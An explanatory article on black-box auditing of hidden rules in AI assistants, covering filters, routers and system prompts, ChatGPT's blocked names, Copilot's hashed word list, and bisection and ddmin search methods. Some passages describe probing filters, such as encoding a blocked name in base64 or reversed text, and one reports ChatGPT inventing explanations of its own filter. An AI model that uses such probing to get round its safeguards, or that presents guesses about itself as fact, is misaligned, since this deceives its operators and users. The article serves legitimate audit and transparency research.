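# Black-Box Auditing of Hidden Rules and Special-Case Behaviour in Deployed AI Assistants

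## What a hidden rule is and where it can sit in an assistant

Black-box auditing, a term from software testing, is the study of a system through its inputs and outputs alone. An auditor sends an input, reads the output, then changes the input slightly and checks whether the output changes. Outsiders use the method on AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to find out whether an undisclosed rule makes the assistant treat particular words, topics, people or customers differently.

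Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a system and read its outputs without seeing its code, instructions or weights (the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make up a model). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with white-box access to the weights and internal computations, and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results. The paper argues against relying on black-box access. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their guesses about which ones are worth trying shape the findings. Still, most outsiders have only black-box access.

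A hidden rule is an undisclosed condition under which a system treats some inputs differently from otherwise similar ones. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates the rule. An auditor looks for hidden rules by making perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input. Two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested form a minimal pair, such as two requests for a job reference that are identical except that one names Maria Keller and the other Maria Kessler.

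### From the user's message to the reply

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a bank's website, "Should I put my savings into gold?" The question passes through several components, or layers, before an answer appears, and a hidden rule can sit in any of them.

The app itself can attach material that the customer never sees, such as the date, stored facts about the customer or a reminder to the model. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for one of the company's models, lists six reminders that Anthropic may send under certain conditions, such as when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) is triggered. One of them, for long conversations, goes at the end of the person's own message. A hidden rule in this layer would change the assistant's behaviour even when the customer's wording stayed the same. For example, the gold question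 might get a frank answer at the start of a chat and a stiff one forty messages later.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the company running the assistant places before the conversation. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, got the most popular chatbots to print theirs, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of a Washington Post article. One rule in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, forbade any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless the user's question clearly called for it. OpenAI seems to have added the rule after users noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. Anna Neumann, a researcher at the German centre RC Trust, told the Post that such instructions take priority over the user's own. RC Trust (2026) lists legal obligations and product goals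 among companies' reasons for writing system prompts.

From the outside, a rule in the system prompt looks like a habit. For example, a bank's assistant may answer a question about gold fluently but never name another bank's product, however the customer asks, and nothing in its reply shows that anything was left out.

An input filter checks the message before it reaches the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers such filters to companies that build assistants, and its *Create your guardrail* describes options that include lists of banned words and descriptions of banned topics. If the bank bans investment advice, a customer who asks the question about gold receives a message the bank wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model. This is the easiest sign to spot, because the customer gets the same sentence however they phrase the rest. The trigger can be harder to find, because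 text that the user never typed can also set off a block. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its model Claude Fable 5, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they also cover memory, search results and files.

Blocks of this kind can give outsiders a distorted picture of the whole system. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when testers counted blocked answers as failures.

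If the message passes, a router may choose which model answers it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any stated intent (such as a request to think hard), and smaller models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model. Some weeks later OpenAI began testing another kind of routing, which could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

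A hidden rule in a router sends the request to a different model, which gives a real answer, so an outsider notices a shift in quality, speed or tone. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that its safeguards diverted to the older Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

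The chosen model then computes a reply from its weights. Training can leave a special case in those weights with no written instruction anywhere, and from outside it looks like a limit of the model's knowledge or skill. For example, the bank's assistant might be vaguer about gold than about silver. Companies can also produce this effect on purpose. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) described a safeguard against requests to help build frontier language models. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the methods include prompt modification, steering vectors (a push applied to the model's internal activations) and light fine-tuning (extra training). The user would still get a reply, but a worse one. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, so a tester drawing requests at random from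 ordinary use would hit it about once in 3,300 tries. The condition and the effect can also sit in different layers here, because the system first detects the topic and can then weaken the reply through added text or altered internals.

An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes one called Guard, which checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. When a reply fails a check, Guard can send the model a repair prompt, check the new answer and pass on only the corrected text. It can also return a fixed text, which is easier to recognise as the work of a filter than a repaired answer that reads like any other. Some output filters cut a reply off halfway, as happened in ChatGPT with a handful of personal names.

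These appearances are only clues to which layer holds the rule, because black-box access gives no way to study a filter apart from the rest of the system, as Casper and colleagues point out.

### Policies, biases and mistakes

Plenty of special treatment is public. OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Under it, a model obeys users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer, so an assistant that declines a request in one of those categories is following a published policy. Published rules can also be surprisingly specific. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 includes an instruction to send people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders and to avoid NEDA, because NEDA's helpline has closed for good. An auditor who swapped the two names in a test would find a striking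 difference, which the published prompt would explain.

Published prompts are often incomplete, though. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish, and the published updates do not apply to the API, which developers use to connect their software to the models. Willison (2026) adds that the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two other Anthropic products, are also missing.

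Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's research safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page document, but users got no sign when their requests triggered it. For those users, it was very close to a hidden rule. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the anger among researchers and the company's reversal within about a day. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to another model. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they take longer to make robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and ship sooner. This matters for auditing because a company can have practical reasons for silence without any wish to deceive, and outsiders still can't tell when a safeguard has been triggered.

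A general bias differs from a hidden rule because it affects all inputs. An assistant that flatters everyone gives flattering answers to both prompts in a minimal pair, so comparing them does not reveal the bias. To detect it, an auditor needs an outside standard, such as human ratings or a second assistant.

Plain errors are harder to distinguish from hidden rules. A model may give the wrong birthplace for one obscure footballer and the right one for another without following any rule. If it also sometimes gets similarly obscure footballers wrong, thin knowledge is enough to explain the error. Errors can also come from an announced rule that misfires. Anthropic says that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, that they sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. If a student's chemistry homework is sent to another model, a published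 policy has misfired, though to the student it may look like a secret ban on homework.

### Why one input has many answers

An assistant can also give two different replies to the very same input. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it gives every candidate token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how far the draw favours the front-runners. As *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a low temperature makes the likeliest tokens still likelier and a high one gives the others more of a chance. In symbols, with $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $\tau$ for the temperature:

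$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. Many systems also drop the least likely candidates before the draw. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the draws within a reply are not independent, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) stresses in its protocol for repeated queries. One early difference can change the rest of the answer.

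A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most likely token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He traced the cause to the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. An outsider can't install that software, and sometimes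 can't set the temperature either. In the experiments for *Audit Without Verification* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 did not accept the temperature setting, nor did GPT-5 on the connection used.

The object of study is the response distribution, which is the range of answers a system gives to one input and the probability of each. A single reply is one draw from that distribution. If an assistant declines a certain question at random one time in five, someone who asks it twice has a 32 percent chance of getting one answer and one refusal, and could easily mistake that for a rule.

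### The question an audit asks

The auditor asks whether the system treats an input differently from its close neighbours in a way the task does not explain. Neighbours are inputs produced by small perturbations. The system treats two inputs differently if their response distributions differ, so for a minimal pair $x$ and $x'$ the auditor compares $P(\cdot \mid x)$ with $P(\cdot \mid x')$.

The last part of the question needs the most judgement. Swapping aspirin for warfarin in a question about doses ought to change the answer, because the drugs differ. Whether swapping one politician for another should change the response to a request for a joke is debatable, since someone can always argue that their public records differ. Auditors can avoid much of this argument by choosing tasks with a fixed right answer. A letter contains the same spelling mistakes whoever signs it, so if an assistant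 corrects them for one signature and refuses for another, the proofreading task doesn't explain the difference.

### Exact strings and meanings

How hard a rule is to find depends heavily on what triggers it. An exact-match rule fires when a particular string appears in the input or output. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a commercial version, in which a company can list up to 10,000 words or phrases of up to three words each and apply the list to user inputs, model replies, or both.

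A ferry company's assistant might have a hidden rule to reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" whenever a message contains the name of a rival, Norvik Lines. "Does Norvik Lines sail on Sundays?" gets this reply, but "Does Norvik Line sail on Sundays?" gets an answer. A question about parking beside the old Norvik Lines building is also refused, though it has nothing to do with the rival's ferries. The assistant refuses nearly every time the exact name appears and answers nearly every time it doesn't, even when the difference is a single letter.

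A meaning-based rule responds to a topic, person or situation however it is worded. AWS also sells this kind of rule, described in *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*. The company that builds the assistant defines a topic in at most 200 characters, with up to five optional sample phrases, and the filter judges each message in context. AWS advises against using the feature to catch single words or names. The short definition leaves many borderline messages for the filter to decide, so even the builder may not know exactly where the rule stops. A meaning-based rule can also quote particular words. The goblin instruction in Codex names specific creatures, but it also covers "other" creatures and exempts relevant mentions, and a language model has to judge both.

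A phone company's assistant might, for example, leave out the free cancellation period when a customer seems likely to leave. It might do so after "My brother pays half as much elsewhere, what happens at renewal?" and after "We're moving abroad in June, how does my contract end?", which share almost no words. Deleting any one word from either message would probably change nothing, and "Can I leave my phone charging overnight?" contains "leave" but does not trigger the omission. If the assistant omits the period in 70 percent of replies to such customers and 20 percent of replies to everyone else, no single reply reveals the rule, and the auditor has no trigger string to find. The rule appears only as a difference between two response distributions, spread over many wordings of the same situation.

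## Exposing an exact-match rule with near-identical inputs

To expose an exact-match rule, a tester starts from an input that gets an odd response and changes one feature to make a minimal pair. If the new input gets a normal response, the changed feature helped cause the odd one.

A single minimal pair is stronger evidence of a rule when the system rarely fails for other reasons. Suppose a chatbot loses one reply in 100 to ordinary faults such as dropped connections. A message containing a certain name gets an error, and the same message with one letter of the name changed gets an answer. If a rule blocks the name 99 times in 100, the probability of this result is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. Without a rule, it is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 percent. The result is 99 times as likely with the rule, and a second pair with the same outcome raises that ratio to 9,801. If ordinary faults stopped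 four replies in ten, the result of one pair would be only about 2.5 times as likely with the rule.

The arithmetic applies only if faults are random. A fault that occurs every time on the same input looks just like a rule, and such faults caused most of the problems in the cases below.

### The variants that do not fire

Suppose the ferry company's assistant refuses to answer "Does Norvik Lines sail on Sundays?" The trigger could be the full name, the word "Norvik", the word "Lines", any mention of a rival company, or any question about Sundays. Sending more messages with the full name will produce more refusals but won't rule out any of these possibilities.

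Variants that the assistant answers help rule out possible triggers. If it answers "Does Norvik Ferries sail on Sundays?", then neither "Norvik" nor a mention of Sundays is enough to trigger a refusal. If it answers the same question about another competitor, the rule does not cover competitors in general. A tester who collects only refusals learns very little about what is blocked.

### The iPhone's missing suggestions

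The journalist Michael Keller ran an early, very large test of this kind for The Daily Beast's *The Apple ‘Kill List’* (2013). iPhones underlined a misspelled word in red, and a double tap opened a menu of suggested corrections. The phone suggested nothing for "abortiom", although "m" is next to "n" on the keyboard and the phone recognised "abortion" when spelled correctly. Keller tested only the suggestions menu, although people often describe this as a test of autocorrect, the feature that changes words during typing.

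His first attempt used an API on the phone that reported which words the software would correct. According to the Tow Center's *Autocorrections on the iPhone*, he noticed that an actual iPhone corrected some words the API did not. He therefore switched to a simulator, a program that mimics a phone fresh from the factory, and scripted it to type and tap as a person would. He needed factory settings because the spell checker can learn from its owner's typing.

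Keller made two misspellings for each of roughly 250,000 words and recorded whether the right word came up. He then tried 12 more misspellings of each of the roughly 20,000 words that looked suspicious, and counted a word as blocked only if all 14 attempts failed. The two stages took about 740,000 attempts, while testing every word 14 times would have taken 3.5 million. In the second stage, as many as 6,000 of the suspicious words turned out not to be blocked.

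Over 14,000 words remained, too many to explain by chance. If the spell checker had randomly missed each word half the time, a given word would have had a 1 in 16,384 chance of failing 14 times in a row, which would have left about 15 of the 250,000 words. Something lasting kept the phone from suggesting the remaining words.

The missing corrections need not reflect a decision about each word. The vast majority of the affected words were technical or very rare, such as "nephrotoxin", "sempstress" and "sheepshank", which nobody has an obvious reason to suppress. The list also included dozens of charged words, such as "abortion", "rape", "murder", "bullet" and "suicide". By the Daily Beast's count, the phone offered corrections for nearly 150,000 words and none for roughly one word in twelve. With that many words affected, some sensitive ones would be among them by accident.

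Limited storage could be an innocent explanation for the missing words, since a phone might keep only common words in its suggestion list, but The Daily Beast gave two reasons to doubt it. The older iOS 3.1.3 had autocorrected many of the charged words, and the newer system still offered "abiogenesis", "lycanthropy" and "pigsticker". The comparison with iOS 3.1.3 is loose because autocorrect is a different feature, though it does show that an earlier iPhone had room for the words. The second reason is stronger, because a list based only on how often people use words would be unlikely to keep "pigsticker" and drop "murder".

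Keller did not compare each charged word with several harmless words of about the same frequency to see how many of those were blocked too. If "murder", "bullet" and "suicide" were blocked and nearly all the harmless words matched to them were not, the case for a deliberate list would be strong. Without that comparison, the most likely explanation is that a large accidental gap in the suggestions overlapped with a small set of words that someone chose to leave out.

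Even if Apple deliberately chose which words to exclude, that would not establish why. A reader quoted on the blog The Dish supposed that Apple wanted to stop innocent typos from turning into offensive words, which would be a courtesy to users rather than censorship. Aaron Sheedy of Nuance, a company that made phone keyboards, told the Daily Beast that the industry called such exclusions the "kill list". Apple declined to comment.

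### The names ChatGPT would not write

Eleven years later, users found a much more abrupt change in behaviour. On 26 November 2024 a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer", and many people tried it over the following weekend. The reply broke off, sometimes mid-word, an error message appeared ("I'm unable to produce a response") and the chat ended. heise online's *ChatGPT's Voldemort* reported that this happened to everyone who tried, although one user on OpenAI's forum said that ChatGPT sometimes did respond.

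Within days people had found five more names that did the same:

- Brian Hood, a mayor in Australia
- Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University
- Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard
- David Faber, a news anchor at CNBC
- Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection regulator

*ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"* (Felton, 2024) reports that ChatGPT repeated "David Meyer" and other spellings, and heise online got it to write "David" and "Mayer" separately. Zittrain's name did not trigger the block when it included his middle initial. These results suggest a filter that matches an exact sequence of characters.

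Other variants showed that the model could handle the name, and that the filter was triggered when the name appeared in readable form in the reply. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a prompt that asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name, but a correct reply would have, and the error came up. In the forum thread that Meigo started, *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a user wrote the name in base64, a scheme that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits, and ChatGPT understood it. Developers who used the models through the API did not see the block.

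Users easily established the rule but not its purpose, so they proposed theories, and their tests eliminated several. Many people decided that the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild had arranged the block, and 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on Reddit's conspiracy forum. But ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", and The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that Rothschild denied having asked for his name to be removed.

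404 Media ruled out another explanation, that OpenAI had blocked writers whose work the New York Times cites in its copyright suit against the company. Turley and Zittrain are among those writers, but the names of others cited in the suit got normal replies. The block also did not cover everyone who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) tested the name of Mark Walters, who had sued in 2023, and it did not trigger the block.

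The European right to have personal data erased could explain why ChatGPT would not say Scorza's name, since he had publicised his own request to OpenAI. It did not explain the case of Zittrain, who said he had never made one. Some people suggested that "David Mayer" was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias, and in his last years the professor had payments frozen and travel plans ruined. *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reports that OpenAI would not tell The New York Times whether the alias was connected to ChatGPT's refusal to say the name.

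In 2023 ChatGPT falsely said Brian Hood was among the guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). Hood threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements. About a month after the threat, a reader of Techdirt, the blog that published *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, noticed that ChatGPT failed on the name "Brian Hood". The filter was therefore publicly visible for about eighteen months before "David Mayer" drew wide attention to it.

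Techdirt then called Ars Technica's explanation speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood dispute and existed to stop ChatGPT from making up claims about people. He added that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. A company's silence is weak evidence, so Techdirt's criticism was fair for the other names.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and by Tuesday 3 December "David Mayer" worked again. The other five names stayed blocked. Zittrain, who knew people at the company, got a fuller explanation for an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). OpenAI told him that ChatGPT blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy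 requests or because the model kept making things up about the person. It said the blocking relied on a patch from early 2023 that it had hardly changed since and planned to replace with something better.

Zittrain's name was blocked even though no one had complained. Around 2023, OpenAI staff spot-checked what ChatGPT said about a few professors and did not like what it made up about him. An outsider could not have learned this by varying the input. The account largely supports Edwards on the date and the purpose, and it is evidence against the assumption that every blocked person had asked for the block.

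People also asked ChatGPT for the cause, but its answers didn't help. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that, after the repair, ChatGPT listed possible causes including "data biases, and incomplete datasets". Its reply to the New York Times was that it wasn't sure what had happened. Before the repair, according to NDTV, it had answered a user that the name closely matched a "sensitive or flagged entity". A language model generates such explanations the same way as any other text, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had access to the filter's list.

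### Copilot's coded word list

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, came with an encoded list of blocked words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded it in 2021. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list had 1,170 words and included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt thought that some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone.

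The list contained hashes, which are numbers that a fixed formula computes from each word. Nobody can read a word off its hash, but anyone who knows the formula can hash a guess and look for the result on the list. The program in Dolan-Gavitt's *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (2021) does this inside a password-cracking tool. It starts from a fixed number $t$ and, for each character $c$ of the word, applies

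$$t \leftarrow (33\,t) \oplus c$$

where $\oplus$ combines the two numbers bit by bit and the program keeps only the last 32 bits. This was not a pure black-box test, since Dolan-Gavitt had the coded list in hand and could check guesses without sending Copilot anything.

Decoding hashes by guessing strings can produce accidental matches. A 32-bit hash can take about 4.3 billion values, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so on average about 49 of them share each value. Trying them all would produce tens of thousands of accidental matches against 1,170 entries, while trying a dictionary of a million real words would produce about 0.3 on average. A match is therefore good evidence if the string is an ordinary English word, but almost no evidence if it is gibberish.

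In the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code containing "gender" or "sex" and that the documentation didn't mention this. The cleanest test is in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, by a developer who blogs as zibowangkangyu. The developer wanted a small function for each column in a table of Canadian cities. Copilot wrote the functions for population, median age, median income and university education. In the function for the share of immigrants, it stopped at three places, each time just before the word "immigrant", and it did the same with "transgender".

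The developer then considered a more ordinary explanation, that programmers seldom analyse those two columns and Copilot had seen few examples. To test this, the developer added a column for the percentage of data scientists, which the Canadian census does not ask about. Copilot wrote that function without trouble. The iPhone study needed this kind of control, a harmless item at least as unusual as the suspicious one. However, the developer did not try misspellings, so the test cannot distinguish a word list from a filter that judges the topic.

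### Where the test fails

Some filters use fuzzy matching, which counts strings close to the listed one as matches. If ChatGPT's filter had worked this way, "David Meyer" would have stopped the reply just as "David Mayer" did. Someone who compared only those two spellings would have seen no difference and might have blamed a general fault. Testers can avoid this mistake by gradually increasing the edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. "Meyer" is one change from "Mayer" and "Meier" is two. An exact rule stops firing at distance one and a fuzzy rule somewhat later, while a rule about the person keeps firing for a description that contains no part of the name. Copilot's hashes hardly allow fuzzy matching, because changing even one letter normally produces a different hash, and the list holds nothing to measure closeness against.

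A rule that needs two conditions at once is harder to find. Suppose the ferry assistant refuses only when a message contains both "Norvik Lines" and "refund". A tester who tries each phrase alone finds nothing. One who starts from a refused message and deletes "refund" gets an answer, and may conclude that "refund" is the whole trigger. The tester can catch this mistake by putting "refund" in a neutral sentence, which the assistant will answer. Searching for such rules from scratch takes many more tests, since 1,000 candidate words need 1,000 tests one at a time but 499,500 in pairs. ChatGPT's blocked names were a mild case, since each needed a first name and a surname side by side. A scan like Keller's, which tried one word at a time, would have missed all six.

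The most common mistake is to take an ordinary fault for a hidden rule. While "David Mayer" was still blocked, heise online pointed out that the cause might be a quirk of training rather than a ban. That caution was reasonable, but a filter was much more likely, because "Mayer" triggered the block while "Meyer" did not, and the error message was identical each time. OpenAI eventually explained that there was a filter and that the name had been added to it by mistake.

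The cause is less clear in the case of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In December 2011 a blogger found that it would not say where to get an abortion, and in some cases in Washington it sent people to anti-abortion clinics instead. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said that the omissions were not intentional and that the product was still in beta. In 2013 the Daily Beast found that Siri now offered a web search for abortion clinics nearby. Either incomplete listings or a rule could have produced the original behaviour. Asking Siri for other specialised clinics in the same cities would have helped to show which, because incomplete listings should have left out some of those too.

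## Narrowing a long input to the part that sets off the rule

The people who tested "David Mayer" already suspected the name. Often a tester has only a long input that gets an odd response, such as a forty-page contract or a folder of code, and doesn't know which part causes it. The tester deletes parts of the input and checks after each deletion whether the odd response still occurs.

### Bisection

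If one short passage is responsible, bisection can find it quickly. The tester cuts the input in half and sends one half. If the odd response occurs, the passage is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. The tester then repeats this with the half that contains the passage. Each test halves the candidates, so 64 paragraphs take six tests and 1,000 take ten.

The method goes wrong if the cut runs through the passage that triggers the rule, or if it separates two keywords that the rule needs together. It can also go wrong by chance when answers vary at random.

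### The commit message that cost $200.98

In April 2026 a programmer with the GitHub username sasha-id used bisection to explain a surprising bill. Their Max 20x subscription to Claude Code included a weekly allowance, and work outside it drew on paid credit that Anthropic calls extra usage. Claude Code had used $200.98 of that credit on one project, although the dashboard showed 86 percent of the week's allowance unused.

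On 25 April sasha-id reported the problem as issue 53262 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. Arthur describes the search in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*. The project kept its history in Git, which stores successive versions of a folder. Each version, or commit, carries a short message from whoever made it. sasha-id copied the project, tried orphan branches (which start without the earlier commits) and then repeatedly halved the commit messages until one string was left, "HERMES.md".

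The five-line reproduction creates an empty Git repository, commits a file called test.txt with the message "add HERMES.md" and asks Claude Code to say hello. Claude Code returned an error message that the user was out of extra usage. The test used nothing from the original project, so the project's code and size could not explain the error, and any other subscriber could run the test in seconds.

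Near-identical messages then showed how narrow the rule was. The request went through with "add hermes.md", so the match was case-sensitive. It also went through with "add HERMES.txt", which means the capitalised name alone was not enough, and with "add AGENTS.md", which means the rule did not cover every file name of that form. A file on disk called HERMES.md caused no trouble as long as the commit message didn't mention it, so the rule was reacting to the commit message and not to the files.

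sasha-id could not have found this by rewording the request, because Claude Code sends recent commit messages along with whatever the user types. Arthur infers that some check ahead of the model scanned the whole package for the string. He suspects that Anthropic wanted to catch outside tools running on flat-rate subscriptions, which the tests can't confirm.

Anthropic's first reply on the issue said it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that led to incorrect billing. The refusal reached the forum Hacker News through homebrewer's thread *HERMES.md* (2026), which drew 512 comments by Arthur's count. Anthropic issued refunds and credits days later.

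On 30 April the developer Theo Browne described similar trouble with "OpenClaw", one such outside tool. When one commenter put the name in a commit message, the session disconnected at once and showed the allowance as fully used. Several others could not reproduce the problem. Arthur takes the mixed results as a sign that the rule applied only to some accounts or was still rolling out. The results would have looked much the same if Anthropic had been withdrawing the rule that day.

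### The ddmin algorithm

Bisection gets stuck when a rule needs material from both halves, because neither half gets the odd response alone. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, solved this problem for inputs that crash a program. Their algorithm, ddmin, also tests what is left of the input when a piece is missing. The elements it removes can be characters, words, sentences or commits. It works as follows:

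1. Cut the input into two pieces and test each alone. If one piece still gets the odd response, keep only that piece and start again.
2. If neither does, test the input with each piece removed in turn. If the odd response survives a removal, discard that piece for good and carry on with the others.
3. If no removal works, cut the pieces in half and repeat the tests with the smaller pieces.
4. Stop when every piece is a single element and removing any one of them ends the odd response.

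Hildebrandt and Zeller work through an input of eight parts in which parts 1, 7 and 8 are all necessary. For example, the ferry company's assistant might refuse an eight-sentence complaint only because sentence 1 names Norvik Lines, sentence 7 asks for a refund and sentence 8 mentions a lawyer.

| Sentences sent | Refused? | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No | Cut into pairs |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, one pair at a time | No | Start removing pairs |
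| 3–8 | No | Put 1–2 back |
| 1–2 and 5–8 | Yes | Discard 3–4 |
| 1–2 and 7–8 | Yes | Discard 5–6 |
| 1, 2, 7 and 8, one at a time | No | Start removing single sentences |
| 2, 7 and 8 | No | Put 1 back |
| 1, 7 and 8 | Yes | Discard 2 |
| 1 and 8, then 1 and 7 | No | Stop |

This takes 17 tests, while trying every possible selection of sentences would take 254.

Hildebrandt and Zeller call the result 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element ends the odd response. A smaller set may still exist, because removing two elements together can preserve the response even when removing either one alone ends it. For instance, someone shrinking a computer program may be able to delete a pair of brackets even though deleting only the opening one breaks the program.

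For an input of $n$ elements, ddmin needs at most about $2\log_2 n$ tests if one element causes the response on its own, and $n^2 + 3n$ in the worst case. For 64 elements, these limits are 12 and 4,288 tests. In one real case, the Mozilla web browser crashed when printing a page of 896 lines, and ddmin found the one line responsible in 57 tests. A 755-character program that crashed a compiler took more than 700 tests, mainly because 77 characters were necessary and ddmin has to try removing each of them.

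Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a faster alternative to ddmin for testers who don't need the shortest input. It shrinks the failing input while growing a working one until the two differ by as little as possible. On the compiler crash it took 59 tests. This gives an auditor a minimal pair, though the two inputs may be long and the text they share may also help set off the rule.

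Zeller also found that a shrunken input can fail for a different reason from the original. When he counted any crash of a text formatter as a failure, a random input of 1,000 characters shrank to two or three. When he required a crash at the same place in the program, more than fifty characters remained. The same can happen with an assistant that has several reasons to refuse, so an auditor should check that the wording of the refusal stays the same throughout the search.

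Delta debugging methods such as ddmin also assume that adding text never switches the effect off. If this is false, ddmin still returns a 1-minimal set, but that set may have been harmless in the original input. Zeller's example is a program that fails whenever a web page opens a tag and never closes it. Suppose a page opens and closes tag A, then opens tag B without closing it. If the first cut falls just after A opens, the first piece contains an unclosed A and the program fails on it. The search then narrows to A, although B caused the original failure.

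### Rules that need several keywords

Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, have searched for such rules on Chinese internet platforms for years. WeChat, China's most popular social media app, blocks a message if it contains every keyword in a listed combination. In an example from Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a rule combining "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif" would block "gif of Xi Jinping" but allow "Xi gif".

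Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) describes a scripted group chat for finding the word combinations that WeChat blocks. The chat has three accounts, one registered to a mainland Chinese phone number and two to Canadian numbers. One Canadian account sends the text of news articles, and the researchers check whether each message reaches the mainland account. If WeChat blocks an article, they still have to work out which few words caused it.

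Their early method needed many messages, which were hard to send because, according to Lantern's summary of the research, WeChat required real phone numbers for registration and banned test accounts that sent too much sensitive material. According to the same summary, the method gave wrong results in 44 percent of test cases, mostly because it missed keywords that appeared more than once in an article. If an article names Xi Jinping twice, deleting either mention leaves the message blocked, so a tester who always compares with the full article will conclude that neither mention matters. ddmin avoids this mistake because it keeps each successful deletion, so the second mention becomes necessary once the first is gone.

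Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, replaced the early method with one that needed 10.3 percent as many messages. By Lantern's figures, the average fell from 342.72 messages per article to 35.47. They borrowed from group testing, which finds a few defective items by testing pools of items (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019, *Group Testing*). A pool tests positive if it contains at least one defective item, whereas WeChat blocks a message only if it contains every keyword in a combination.

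Their algorithm finds the edges of each keyword by bisection. Suppose WeChat blocks an article of 1,000 characters. The tester uses bisection to find the longest cut from the front that leaves the article blocked. The first character after the cut must begin a keyword, since removing it would unblock the article. Another bisection finds where the keyword ends. The tester then includes that keyword in every message and searches the remaining text for the next one. Each edge takes about ten messages, so a rule with two keywords takes about 40. The published code, *censored keyword isolation*, includes versions for platforms where the keywords must appear in a certain order.

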